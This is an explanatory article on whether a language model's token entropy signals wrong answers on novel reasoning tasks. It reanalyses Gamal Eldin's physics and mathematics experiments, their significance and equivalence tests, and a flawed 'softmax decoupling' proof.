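# Whether a language model's output entropy tracks its correctness on novel reasoning tasks

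## What output entropy is and how it is measured

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The model's output entropy is the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of spread that Claude Shannon introduced into information theory in 1948. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Researchers often interpret it as the model's uncertainty about what it is writing.

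If that reading is right, entropy should rise when a model is wrong, which would give an easy way to flag likely errors before anyone checks the answers. The evidence is mixed. In *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, Gamal Eldin (2026) gave physics problems to a model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Average entropy hardly changed between textbook problems and problems with invented physical laws and constants, while accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. In *Entropy Sentinel*, however, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) found that wrong answers to mathematics and science questions tend to come with higher entropy than right ones. Some of the apparent conflict arises because the studies computed different quantities and called them both entropy, so the definitions are especially important here.

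### From logits to entropy

The pieces of text are tokens: whole words, parts of words, digits, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step it produces a raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers, so a function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(x_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_j / τ)

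Here x_i is the logit of token i, and τ is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. At τ = 1 the formula uses the logits unchanged. The software then picks a token according to the probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes new logits for the longer text. A 500-token response therefore comes with 500 probability distributions.

Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of one of these distributions:

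H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

The term −log p_i is small for a probable token and large for an improbable one, so it measures surprise. Entropy is the average surprise, with each token weighted by its probability. Its unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

Gamal Eldin gives two examples in which only two tokens are possible. If their logits are equal, each token has probability 0.5, and the entropy is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats. Raising the first logit by ln 99, about 4.6, changes the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01. The entropy is then 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.056 nats, most of which comes from the unlikely token. In general, entropy ranges from zero, when one token has all the probability, to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 11.5 nats for 100,000 tokens.

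### Why anyone expected entropy to signal error

The expectation comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text to give high probability to the token that actually comes next. It scores best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Text nearly always continues "The capital of France is" in the same way, so a well-trained model concentrates its probability on that continuation. Where the training text provides little evidence for any particular continuation, the model scores best by spreading its probability across many. A spread-out distribution should then mean that the model has little evidence for its choice, in which case it will often choose badly.

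Entropy does not always track correctness. "So", "hence" and "therefore" may all fit the next slot in a derivation, and a model that divides its probability among them has high entropy even though it is perhaps certain of the mathematics. A model that has thoroughly learned a wrong pattern can put 0.99 on the wrong token, which gives it low entropy. How well entropy tracks error therefore has to be measured by experiment.

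Early experiments were encouraging. Gamal Eldin, like Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, cites *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) as part of the evidence that a model's probabilities carry information about whether its answers are right. That result is now dated, because the models of 2022 came before the current practice of training models to write a long reasoning trace before the final answer. Probabilities that predict correctness better than chance can still be far from reliable.

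### One number per response

Entropy is measured at each token, so to compare it with the correctness of a whole answer, every study has to combine hundreds or thousands of token entropies into one number. There are several ways to do this.

A five-token response might have entropies of 0.02, 0.01, 0.69, 0.03 and 0.00 nats. Their mean is 0.15, their sum is 0.75, their maximum is 0.69, and their median (the 50% quantile) is 0.02. The one uncertain token determines the maximum but has little effect on the median. The sum also grows with length, so repeating the same five values would double the sum but leave the mean unchanged. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro computed all of these summaries for each response, with quantiles from 10% to 90%, and used them together as inputs to a small classifier because no single summary was the best predictor on every model and test.

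Entropy can also be averaged over a short run of tokens. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *ARES* with a sliding window, because they held that a single high value may come from a comma or a function word, whereas a real fork in the reasoning keeps entropy high across several tokens. Windows of four to eight tokens were best at identifying the important points in the reasoning. They set the cutoff for high entropy at the 95th percentile of the tokens in a response.

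The most common summary of a response's entropy is its mean entropy, the plain average over all tokens. Gamal Eldin then averaged these means over all the responses in a group of tasks to get a category mean. Each average discards information, and the first loses where in the response the uncertainty occurred.

### Related scores

Many studies of "confidence" or "certainty" use a score closely related to entropy. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these scores on the same responses, and the definitions below largely follow that paper. The last two columns give each score, in natural logarithms, for the two-token examples above.

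| Score | Definition for one token position | Greater certainty gives | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.99, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | −Σ p log p | a lower score | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Negative log-likelihood | −log of the probability of the token actually written | a lower score | 0.693 | 0.010 for the likelier token, 4.605 for the other |
| Self-certainty | average of −log p over the K most probable tokens (here K = 2) | a higher score | 0.693 | 2.308 |
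| Maximum probability | probability of the top token, or its logarithm | a higher score | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Logit gap | log probability of the top token minus that of a lower-ranked one | a higher score | 0 | 4.595 |

Negative log-likelihood depends on which token was sampled. Entropy is its average over many tokens sampled from the same distribution. Self-certainty rises as the probabilities of lower-ranked tokens shrink towards zero, because the negative logarithms of tiny probabilities are large. It is therefore very sensitive to tokens far down the ranking, which contribute almost nothing to entropy. Zhou and colleagues measured the logit gap between the first and twentieth tokens (K = 20). They also used negative entropy, which is entropy with the sign flipped so that higher means more certain. These scores do not always agree, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

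### Temperature

Changing the temperature τ changes the entropy even though the model and its logits stay the same. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at τ = 1, a ratio of 4 to 1, which gives an entropy of 0.500 nats. Lowering τ to 0.5 squares the ratio to 16 to 1, so the probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06 and the entropy drops to 0.224 nats. Lowering τ to 0.1 raises the original ratio to the tenth power, over a million to one, and the entropy drops to about 0.00001 nats.

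Temperature also affects which tokens the software picks, and some software reports the probabilities from before the division by τ. In that case, temperature affects the reported entropy only indirectly, by changing the text that the model generates. To interpret an entropy figure properly, a reader would want to know both the sampling temperature and the temperature at which the probabilities were read.

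The studies used different sampling temperatures. Gamal Eldin ran the physics problems at τ = 0.1 and repeated them at 0.3 and 1.0; mean entropy was lower at lower temperatures. A larger follow-up on mathematics, with OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, used the provider's default settings. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro generated their responses at 0.5. The same entropy value, such as 0.2 nats, may therefore describe quite different behaviour in different studies. Comparisons between groups of tasks within a single study, at one setting, are much more reliable.

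### Looking only at the top tokens

The entropy formula sums over the entire vocabulary, but commercial interfaces that report probabilities have typically returned only the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step. Some researchers sum over only those tokens. Others first renormalise the probabilities, dividing each by their total so that they add up to one.

If one token has probability 0.5, another has 0.2, and thirty more have 0.01 each, the full entropy is 2.05 nats. The top 20 tokens hold 0.88 of the probability and give an entropy of 1.50 nats without renormalising, or 1.57 with it. The top 10 hold 0.78 and give 1.04 or 1.08. Truncating to the top tokens can only understate the entropy, with or without renormalising, and here keeping only the top 10 loses about half of it.

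The two versions fail differently when the model is very uncertain. If 1,000 tokens were equally likely, the true entropy would be 6.91 nats. Using the top 10 with renormalising would give 2.30, the maximum for ten tokens. Without renormalising, the result would be 0.07, because those ten tokens hold only 1% of the probability. That is almost the same as in the 99-to-1 example, where the model was nearly certain. Such flat distributions should be rare in the middle of a worked solution, where a handful of tokens usually take nearly all the probability, so the entropy lost is probably small for most tokens. But the loss is largest for very uncertain tokens, which are the ones that matter for detecting errors.

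Gamal Eldin computed entropy from the 10 most probable tokens, after renormalising their probabilities. Zhou and colleagues used the top 20 without renormalising, as did Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, who chose 20 because it was the most that commercial interfaces offered.

### The tests and the models

Studies in this literature often use four sets of questions. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic word problems that take two to eight steps. MATH contains competition problems sorted by difficulty, with Level 5 the hardest. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, originally multiple-choice, and GPQA-Diamond is a selected subset of them. All four measure difficulty, which is separate from novelty. A task is novel if a model cannot answer it by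 recalling a solution from its training, so a hard contest problem that has been on the web for years may not be novel.

Researchers can study only models whose probabilities are released, and the leading commercial models increasingly withhold them. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists log probabilities and the temperature setting among the features to remove from any request that has the model reason before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning switched off, so they return no log probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return them when reasoning is off, but answers without a reasoning trace are less interesting here.

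Anthropic's compatibility layer lets software written for OpenAI's models call its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for log probabilities and leaves that field of the response empty. xAI's *Inference API* states that xAI's system also ignores requests for the top tokens' probabilities, and does so silently, for Grok models from grok-4.20 onwards.

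Google has stopped offering log probabilities in its newest Gemini models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced the feature for Gemini models in July 2025 as a way to see into the model's choices. Later, a developer reported in a forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests for log probabilities from two Gemini 3 models had begun to fail that day with a message that the models did not support them. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug. The reply was that it was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log probabilities. A forum answer carries less weight than formal documentation, but this one fits what both developers saw.

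Outside researchers have therefore mostly used open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone run them and read the full distribution, and small or older commercial models. Gamal Eldin used three open-weight Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini. Zhou and colleagues tested five open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tested nine, with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Nearly all the published evidence on entropy and correctness comes from models of these kinds. For now, only the companies running the strongest systems of late 2026 are in a good position to find out whether those systems behave the same way.

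## The experiment that found flat entropy and falling accuracy

A small experiment with 18 physics questions and a larger follow-up on mathematics found that entropy stayed flat while accuracy collapsed. Gamal Eldin published a third version of the paper in November 2026. It drops an earlier claim that entropy gives no signal at all for telling right answers from wrong ones, and narrows the theoretical argument behind that claim. The measurements are unchanged.

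### Eighteen physics problems

The questions fall into three groups of six. "Kepler" tasks ask for textbook results that appear often in training data. In one, a planet 1 astronomical unit from its star has a period of one year, and the model must give the period of a second planet 4 units from the same star, which is 8 years by Kepler's third law.

"Newton" tasks alter a law or a constant, so the model has to derive the answer. In one task, gravity weakens with distance r as r^−2.5 instead of r^−2, and the model has to find the speed of a circular orbit. The usual method of setting the gravitational force equal to mv²/r still works, but the speed now falls as r^−0.75 rather than the textbook r^−0.5.

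"Newton OOD" (out-of-distribution) tasks involve changes that should lie beyond anything in the training data. One task is to find the ratio of hydrogen's ground-state energies in Bohr's model of the atom before and after multiplying the reduced Planck constant ħ by 7.3 and cutting the fine-structure constant α to a tenth. In that model, the energy is proportional to α² if the electron's mass and the speed of light stay the same, so it falls to a hundredth and the change to ħ makes no difference.

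The three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, answered the questions at a temperature of 0.1. Gamal Eldin worked out the correct answers before running the models, and the responses were then scored by hand as 1 or 0. A response earned a 1 only if it reached the right conclusion through a valid derivation. A plausible explanation with a wrong conclusion got a 0, as did correct steps that never reached an answer.

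The standard deviation in the table is the spread of the six responses' mean entropies around their category mean.

| Model | Group | Category mean (nats) | Standard deviation | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Kepler | 0.339 | 0.089 | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| 3B | Newton | 0.361 | 0.074 | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 3B | Newton OOD | 0.357 | 0.062 | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 8B | Kepler | 0.360 | 0.120 | 4 of 6 (67%) |
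| 8B | Newton | 0.354 | 0.090 | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| 8B | Newton OOD | 0.332 | 0.083 | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 70B | Kepler | 0.091 | 0.012 | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| 70B | Newton | 0.103 | 0.031 | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| 70B | Newton OOD | 0.102 | 0.009 | 1 of 6 (17%) |

The contrast is clearest for the 70B model, which solved every Kepler task and only one OOD task, while its entropy rose from 0.091 to 0.102 nats. The 8B model's entropy was slightly lower on the OOD tasks than on the Kepler tasks, whereas a warning signal should be higher on the OOD tasks. Gamal Eldin had decided beforehand to call entropy flat if a model's three category means spanned less than 0.10 nats. All three models met that standard, with spans of about 0.01 to 0.03 nats.

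All of these models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which would probably solve most of the 18 tasks. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence about current systems. The experiment also cannot show whether current systems' entropy would stay flat on new problems that are too hard for them.

The novelty of the tasks is also a matter of judgement. One Newton task asks whether circular orbits would be stable if gravity followed an inverse-cube law, which is a classic exercise in mechanics courses. Another asks what happens to a damped oscillator when both the damping and the spring constant double, which requires no invented physics. The groups also differ in more than novelty, since most Kepler tasks have a short numerical answer, while several OOD tasks call for long derivations. One OOD task asks which physical constants and relationships would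 survive in a spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space. Even a careful physicist might struggle to mark an answer to that as simply right or wrong. The fall in accuracy could therefore come from difficulty, length or format as well as from unfamiliarity.

### A larger test that varied difficulty

Six tasks per group is very few, so Gamal Eldin ran a second experiment with 1,000 problems per group. It used a model from a different company, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A program checked the final answers against the published solutions, which removed human judgement from the scoring.

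| Group | Source | Category mean (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | GSM8K | 0.1724 | 95.0% |
| Medium | MATH Level 3 | 0.1670 | 81.9% |
| Hard | MATH Level 5 | 0.1861 | 61.8% |

Accuracy fell by 33 percentage points from Easy to Hard, far more than the margin of error of about 3 points with 1,000 problems in each group. Entropy differed by at most 0.019 nats between groups. It was lowest on the Medium problems, even though the model made more than three times as many mistakes there as on the Easy ones. One possible reason is that GSM8K solutions contain more ordinary prose, which can be phrased in many ways, while MATH solutions contain more symbols.

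The three groups differ in difficulty, though, and the design does not make the harder ones more novel. GSM8K and MATH date from 2021, and their problems and solutions had been on the web for about three years when OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini. Gamal Eldin still treats the Hard group as the counterpart of the Newton OOD tasks. The replication supports the claim that average entropy can stay nearly flat while difficulty rises, but the claim about novelty still depends on the 18 physics tasks.

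### Checking the significance tests

The paper's original evidence that entropy stayed flat on those 18 tasks was a set of significance tests. Each test compared two groups and produced a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true means were equal. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. Gamal Eldin states that p was at least 0.568 for every pair of groups in every model, which would mean that none of the differences was close to significant.

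The published means and standard deviations are enough to repeat these tests. The check below is not in the paper. It uses Welch's t-test, which is the test the paper names and the one that Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends when two groups may have different spreads. The test statistic t is the difference between the means divided by the standard error, an estimate of how much that difference would vary from one sample of tasks to another:

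t = (M₂ − M₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

M is a group's mean, s its standard deviation and n its number of tasks. For the 70B model on Kepler and OOD tasks, the calculation goes as follows:

- The difference in means is 0.102 − 0.091 = 0.011 nats.
- The squared standard deviations are 0.012² = 0.000144 and 0.009² = 0.000081. They add up to 0.000225.
- Dividing by 6 gives 0.0000375, and the square root of that is 0.0061, the standard error.
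- t is therefore 0.011 / 0.0061, or about 1.80.

Welch's formula gives about 9.3 degrees of freedom, which adjusts the test for the small sample. The resulting p-value is about 0.10. The same steps for Kepler against Newton give t = 0.88 and p = 0.41. Both p-values are well below 0.568.

Rounding in the published table cannot explain the gap. Even if every figure were off by as much as rounding allows, in whichever direction raises p the most, p for the Kepler–OOD comparison would reach only about 0.15. The paper's supplement also supports the lower value. Its 90% confidence interval for this difference runs from zero to 0.022 nats, and such an interval touches zero only when p is about 0.10. For the two smaller models, the recomputed p-values are all about 0.65 or higher, so the paper's description of them is roughly right.

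A p-value of 0.10 is still not significant by the usual standard, but it hardly suggests that there was no difference. It comes from the most important comparison, in which accuracy fell from 100% to 17% and entropy moved in the direction expected of a useful warning signal.

### Why a non-significant difference is not equality

Even a p-value of 0.568 would not have shown that the entropies were equal. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) say that interpreting non-significant results as "no difference" is one of the most widespread errors in science. The p-value alone cannot distinguish between the absence of a meaningful difference and a difference that the sample is too small or too variable to reveal.

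A test's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. The supplement to the third version reports the smallest difference that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting. For the 8B model on Kepler and Newton tasks, this was 0.192 nats, more than half the model's average entropy. If the model's true entropy had been 50% higher on one group than on the other, the experiment would quite often have missed it. The 70B model's responses varied less, so the corresponding differences were much smaller, between 0.019 and 0.045 nats. The observed Kepler–OOD difference was smaller still, at 0.011 nats. If that is exactly the true difference, a repeat of the experiment with six new tasks per group would find it significant only a little over one time in three.

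A researcher can support a claim that entropy is flat with an equivalence test. The researcher starts by assuming that the means differ by a meaningful amount, rather than that they are equal as in an ordinary test, and looks for evidence against that assumption. This requires first choosing a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, which here is 0.10 nats in either direction. The researcher then tests whether the data rule out a true difference above +0.10 and, separately, whether they rule out one below −0.10. If the data rule out both, the groups count as equivalent.

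When each of the two tests uses the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The confidence level is 90% instead of the usual 95% because each test leaves 5% outside one end of the interval.

Gamal Eldin added equivalence tests in the third version, after the data had been collected. The table combines them with the accuracy results. Its last column, which is not in the paper, gives a p-value for each change in accuracy.

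| Model | Comparison | Entropy difference (nats) | 90% interval | Equivalent within ±0.10? | Correct answers | p for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Kepler to Newton | +0.022 | −0.064 to +0.108 | No | 4 to 1 | 0.24 |
| 3B | Kepler to OOD | +0.018 | −0.063 to +0.099 | Yes | 4 to 1 | 0.24 |
| 3B | Newton to OOD | −0.004 | −0.076 to +0.068 | Yes | 1 to 1 | 1.00 |
| 8B | Kepler to Newton | −0.006 | −0.118 to +0.106 | No | 4 to 0 | 0.06 |
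| 8B | Kepler to OOD | −0.028 | −0.137 to +0.081 | No | 4 to 1 | 0.24 |
| 8B | Newton to OOD | −0.022 | −0.113 to +0.069 | No | 0 to 1 | 1.00 |
| 70B | Kepler to Newton | +0.012 | −0.014 to +0.038 | Yes | 6 to 4 | 0.45 |
| 70B | Kepler to OOD | +0.011 | 0.000 to +0.022 | Yes | 6 to 1 | 0.015 |
| 70B | Newton to OOD | −0.001 | −0.027 to +0.025 | Yes | 4 to 1 | 0.24 |

Five of the nine comparisons pass: all three for the 70B model, two for the 3B model and none for the 8B model. A "No" does not mean that entropy differed between the groups. The 8B model's Kepler and Newton means are only 0.006 nats apart, but its responses varied so much that the true difference could be larger than 0.10. Gamal Eldin accepts that the physics experiment was too small to establish equivalence for the 3B and 8B models. Even if the true means were identical, the 8B model's comparisons with the Kepler group would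 need about 19 tasks per group to have an 80% chance of passing, according to the sample-size formula Lakens gives.

The GPT-4o-mini replication has no equivalence tests, because the paper does not report the standard deviations they require, but their results can be roughly estimated. With 1,000 problems per group, the largest difference, 0.019 nats, would pass an equivalence test with the ±0.10 margin unless the standard deviation were above about 1.1 nats, which is several times the mean and highly unlikely. With samples this large, the same difference would also be statistically significant unless the standard deviation were above about 0.22 nats. In the Llama experiments, the standard deviation was never more than a third of the mean, which would be about 0.06 nats here. So GPT-4o-mini's entropy probably did rise between Level 3 and Level 5, but by an amount that is negligible by the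 paper's standard.

### How large is 0.10 nats?

The finding of flat entropy depends on treating changes smaller than 0.10 nats as too small to matter. That margin is too wide for the 70B model and made passing the test nearly automatic. The model's average entropy on Kepler tasks is 0.091 nats, which is less than the margin. Its entropy on the OOD tasks could double to 0.182 nats, or fall to zero with the model putting all its probability on a single token at every step, and still count as flat.

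The same 0.10-nat margin is much stricter for the small models. It is about one standard deviation across responses for the 8B model and more than nine for the 70B model on Kepler and OOD tasks. The 70B model's observed rise of 0.011 nats is small compared with the margin, but it is about one standard deviation. Many fields would count that as a large effect, though an estimate from twelve responses is very uncertain.

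Tomek and colleagues advise researchers to choose the margin based on what is at stake and to justify it openly. One way to do that here is to estimate how much a category's mean entropy should rise if entropy tracks errors. *REWIND* (2026) sampled repeated answers to MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and found a mean entropy of 0.177 nats for correct responses and 0.371 for incorrect ones. This gap of 0.194 nats was enough to distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well. If the same two means held in every category, a category's mean entropy would change only with its mix of right and wrong answers, and a 33-point fall in accuracy would raise it by 0.33 × 0.194, or about 0.06 nats. That rise would count as flat under the 0.10 margin, so the margin is too wide to separate a useful error signal from no signal.

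The 70B model has lower entropy overall, so a similar calculation for it uses the ratio of incorrect to correct entropy, which was about 2.1 in *REWIND*. If that ratio held for the 70B model, its correct responses would average 0.091 nats and its incorrect ones 0.191. The OOD group, with one correct response and five incorrect, would average 0.174. The rise of 0.083 nats would again fall within the margin.

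The measurements are better evidence for Gamal Eldin than the margin is. The 70B model's entropy on the OOD tasks averaged 0.102 nats, far below 0.174, and the confidence interval rules out a rise of more than about 0.022. GPT-4o-mini's entropy rose by 0.014 nats between the Easy and Hard groups, compared with the 0.06 that the gap in *REWIND* would imply. In both cases the category mean moved less than it would have if errors had that much extra entropy and nothing else about the text changed. It is doubtful that nothing else changed, because different kinds of problem produce different kinds of text, which may differ in entropy even when the answers are right.

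A relative margin would have avoided some of the trouble. For generic drugs, as Tomek and colleagues note, the usual rule is that the 90% interval for the ratio between two averages must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. There is no particular reason to use those limits for entropy, but applying them shows how much the result depends on the margin. Dividing the 70B model's intervals by the mean of the first group in each pair gives approximate ratios. The interval runs from 0.85 to 1.42 for Kepler to Newton and from 0.74 to 1.24 for Newton to OOD, so both fail. For Kepler to OOD, it runs from 1.00 to about 1.25, right at the limit. The 70B model passed every test at ±0.10 nats but would pass at most one under this rule.

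### How firm is the fall in accuracy?

The contrast between flat entropy and falling accuracy also depends on a real drop in accuracy, but each group had only six tasks, so the percentages are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 54% to 100% for six correct out of six, and under 1% to 64% for one out of six.

Fisher's exact test suits such small counts because it considers every way the correct answers could be distributed across the tasks. The 70B model got 7 of its 12 Kepler and OOD tasks right. If the two groups were equally hard, all 792 ways of choosing 7 tasks from 12 would be equally likely. Six of those ways match the observed result, in which all six Kepler tasks and one OOD task were correct. Another six give the reverse, which would be just as extreme, so the p-value is 12/792, or about 0.015.

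For the 3B model, which solved 4 Kepler tasks and 1 OOD task, there are again 792 possibilities, and 192 of them are at least as lopsided as the observed one, giving a p-value of 0.24. Of the nine accuracy comparisons, only the 70B model's drop from Kepler to OOD is significant at the conventional 0.05 level. By the standard the paper originally used to call entropy flat, the 3B model's accuracy would also be flat.

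Together, the three models succeeded in 14 of 18 attempts at Kepler tasks, 5 of 18 at Newton tasks and 3 of 18 at OOD tasks. The models all faced the same questions, so these are not 18 independent trials, but the pattern is consistent enough that the altered problems were almost certainly harder for them. There are too few tasks to measure any single model's accuracy precisely. Gamal Eldin remarks that all three models scored 17% on the OOD tasks despite a 23-fold difference in size, but each model solved only one of those tasks, and solving one more would have doubled its score to 33%.

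### What the paper leaves open

Gamal Eldin got a similar result in the reruns at higher temperatures. At all three settings, average entropy on the Newton tasks stayed between 0.90 and 1.15 times its level on the Kepler tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, but the paper doesn't give this ratio for the OOD tasks, where accuracy fell furthest, or any accuracy figures for the reruns.

The paper lists several limitations. The physics experiment is small. The replication covers only mathematics with answers a program can check, so code, factual questions and open-ended reasoning remain untested. It also relies on only the ten most probable tokens at each step.

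The most important limitation is that both experiments compare averages over groups of tasks. Neither tests whether wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones on problems of the same kind, and such a difference can exist even when the group averages are flat. The third version acknowledges this and promises an item-level analysis comparing each response's entropy with its correctness, along with the missing standard deviations for the replication. The analysis had not appeared as of early December 2026. According to Gamal Eldin, the code and raw results are in a public repository, so someone else could also do the analysis.

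Other researchers have made this comparison on the same models with different problems. They usually report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen incorrect one; guessing would achieve 0.5. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.68 for the mean entropy of GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K, the easy set in the replication. This was based on 500 responses that another model had marked as right or wrong. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) tested the three Llama models on many variations of arithmetic, finance and engineering problems. For the 8B model, entropy was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.53.

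## Whether a fixed model's entropy must be blind to its errors

The category means in Gamal Eldin's experiments could have stayed flat because of the particular tasks and models, or because entropy cannot respond to error in any model of this kind. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Gamal Eldin argued for the second explanation, using a proof named the softmax decoupling theorem. If the proof were sound, entropy could separate right answers from wrong ones only by luck, and the studies that found it doing so would need another explanation. But the proof has a gap, and in the third version Gamal Eldin withdraws the conclusion and instead makes a claim about the effects of a model's uncertainty, rather than what it reveals.

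### The original argument

The theorem covers transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, once their weights (another name for parameters) no longer change. It runs as follows:

1. With fixed weights θ, a given context always produces the same logits. The context is all the text so far, including whatever the model has already written.
2. At a fixed temperature τ, softmax turns those logits into the same probabilities, which have only one entropy. Token entropy is therefore a function of three things: H = f(θ, τ, context).
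3. No variable in this calculation stands for the correctness of the answer, or for the physical temperature and power consumption of the hardware.
4. Entropy is therefore independent of whether the context is familiar or requires reasoning beyond the training data.
5. As a corollary, entropy gives no signal for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Steps 1 to 3 are right, but step 4 does not follow from them. A function of the context can depend on any property of the context, including properties that do not appear in its formula. For example, an email's length depends only on its text, and we can calculate it without knowing what spam is, but length can still help identify spam if spam tends to be longer than other email. Likewise, familiar and unfamiliar physics problems are different texts, so they can produce different logits and entropies.

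The argument confuses two meanings of "independent". Entropy is independent of correctness in that correctness is not one of its inputs. Statistical independence is a much stronger condition. It means that knowing an answer's entropy does not help predict whether the answer is right. The corollary requires statistical independence, which steps 1 to 3 do not establish.

In the third version, Gamal Eldin uses the earlier pair of two-token contexts as a counterexample. With the same weights and temperature, logits of (0, 0) give an entropy of 0.693 nats and logits of (ln 99, 0) give 0.056. If the (0, 0) contexts are the unfamiliar ones, entropy identifies them perfectly, which step 4 rules out.

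Suppose the model in this example meets both contexts equally often and its probabilities are accurate, so it is right 99% of the time in the familiar context and 50% of the time in the unfamiliar one. Entropy then has an AUROC of 0.82 for separating right tokens from wrong ones. Now suppose that the token with a probability of 0.99 is wrong and that both tokens are acceptable in the unfamiliar context. High-entropy tokens are then more likely to be right, and the AUROC is close to 0. The softmax calculation is identical in both cases, so it does not determine how well entropy tracks error.

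Entropy cannot reflect an error that arises only because the world has changed. Suppose someone asks a fixed model to name the reigning world chess champion, once before the title changes hands and once after. The prompt and the weights are the same, so the model computes the same probabilities and the same entropy, even though the answer has gone from right to wrong. Entropy can reflect an error only if something in the weights or the context is related to that error.

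### What the third version claims

Gamal Eldin now restates the theorem as a proposition limited to what the proof establishes, and thanks Rafał Wrona for comments on its scope. The definition of decoupling no longer equates it with statistical independence between entropy and accuracy. Gamal Eldin also accepts that entropy may separate right answers from wrong ones to any degree. The remaining claim is that entropy is "causally inert" in a fixed model.

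This claim depends on a distinction between descriptive uncertainty, which carries information about a system's errors, and regulatory uncertainty, which changes the system's state or the energy it uses. The difference is like that between a thermometer, which shows a room's temperature, and a thermostat, which uses the temperature to turn the heating on and off.

The new corollary, that descriptive uncertainty does not entail regulatory uncertainty, is correct but modest. It shows only that an informative signal could have no effect on the model's behavior. Gamal Eldin's further claim, that current language models have no regulatory uncertainty when they generate text, needs separate support.

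Gamal Eldin sets out two conditions for it. With s for the system's state, x for its input, ε for the size of its error and E for the energy an operation uses, they can be written like this:

- **Informational coupling:** s_{t+1} = F(s_t, x_t, ε_t), where F changes with ε. A different error would have put the system into a different state.
- **Energetic coupling:** ∂E/∂ε > 0. A larger error makes the operation use more energy.

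Regulatory uncertainty requires informational coupling. Gamal Eldin calls the combination of informational and energetic coupling "full thermodynamic coupling." These conditions refer to error, while entropy measures uncertainty, and a system can respond to its own uncertainty with no way to find out whether it is wrong.

The thermodynamic language comes from Landauer's principle. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing one bit of information must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that dissipates power P for a time t can therefore erase at most Pt / (k_B T ln 2) bits.

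Landauer's minimum is the same whether the bit belongs to a right answer or a wrong one, so the principle does not link energy to error. The minimum is also far below what real hardware uses. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, measured about 3.1 joules per token for an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters serving one request at a time. That is roughly 10²¹ times Landauer's minimum for one bit. Gamal Eldin presents the coupling conditions as an addition to the principle, and they need their own justification.

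### An outside filter

Suppose a program measures the entropy of each answer and makes the model try again when the entropy is high. In the two-token example, the program could accept a single sample at 0.056 nats but draw five at 0.693. If the probabilities are accurate, it would draw an average of 2.3 samples when the first is right and 4.9 when the first is wrong. Energy use would then rise with error, and entropy would determine how many samples the model generates, although its weights never change.

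One could reply that the filter regulates and the model still only describes, just as a thermometer wired to a boiler is still a thermometer. This is reasonable if the subject is the model in isolation. But people mostly use models inside larger software, so anyone making a claim about "current systems" has to specify what the system includes.

### A model that reasons longer on hard problems

Difficulty can also affect energy use without any filter. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, reports that token use rises roughly exponentially with difficulty and that essentially every model produces longer reasoning traces on harder tasks. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports longer responses to harder problems even from models not specially trained to reason. Models make more mistakes on harder problems, and every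 extra token uses energy, so wrong answers should tend to use more energy than right ones. Gamal Eldin discusses this objection in the third version but still concludes that current systems lack both kinds of coupling when they generate text.

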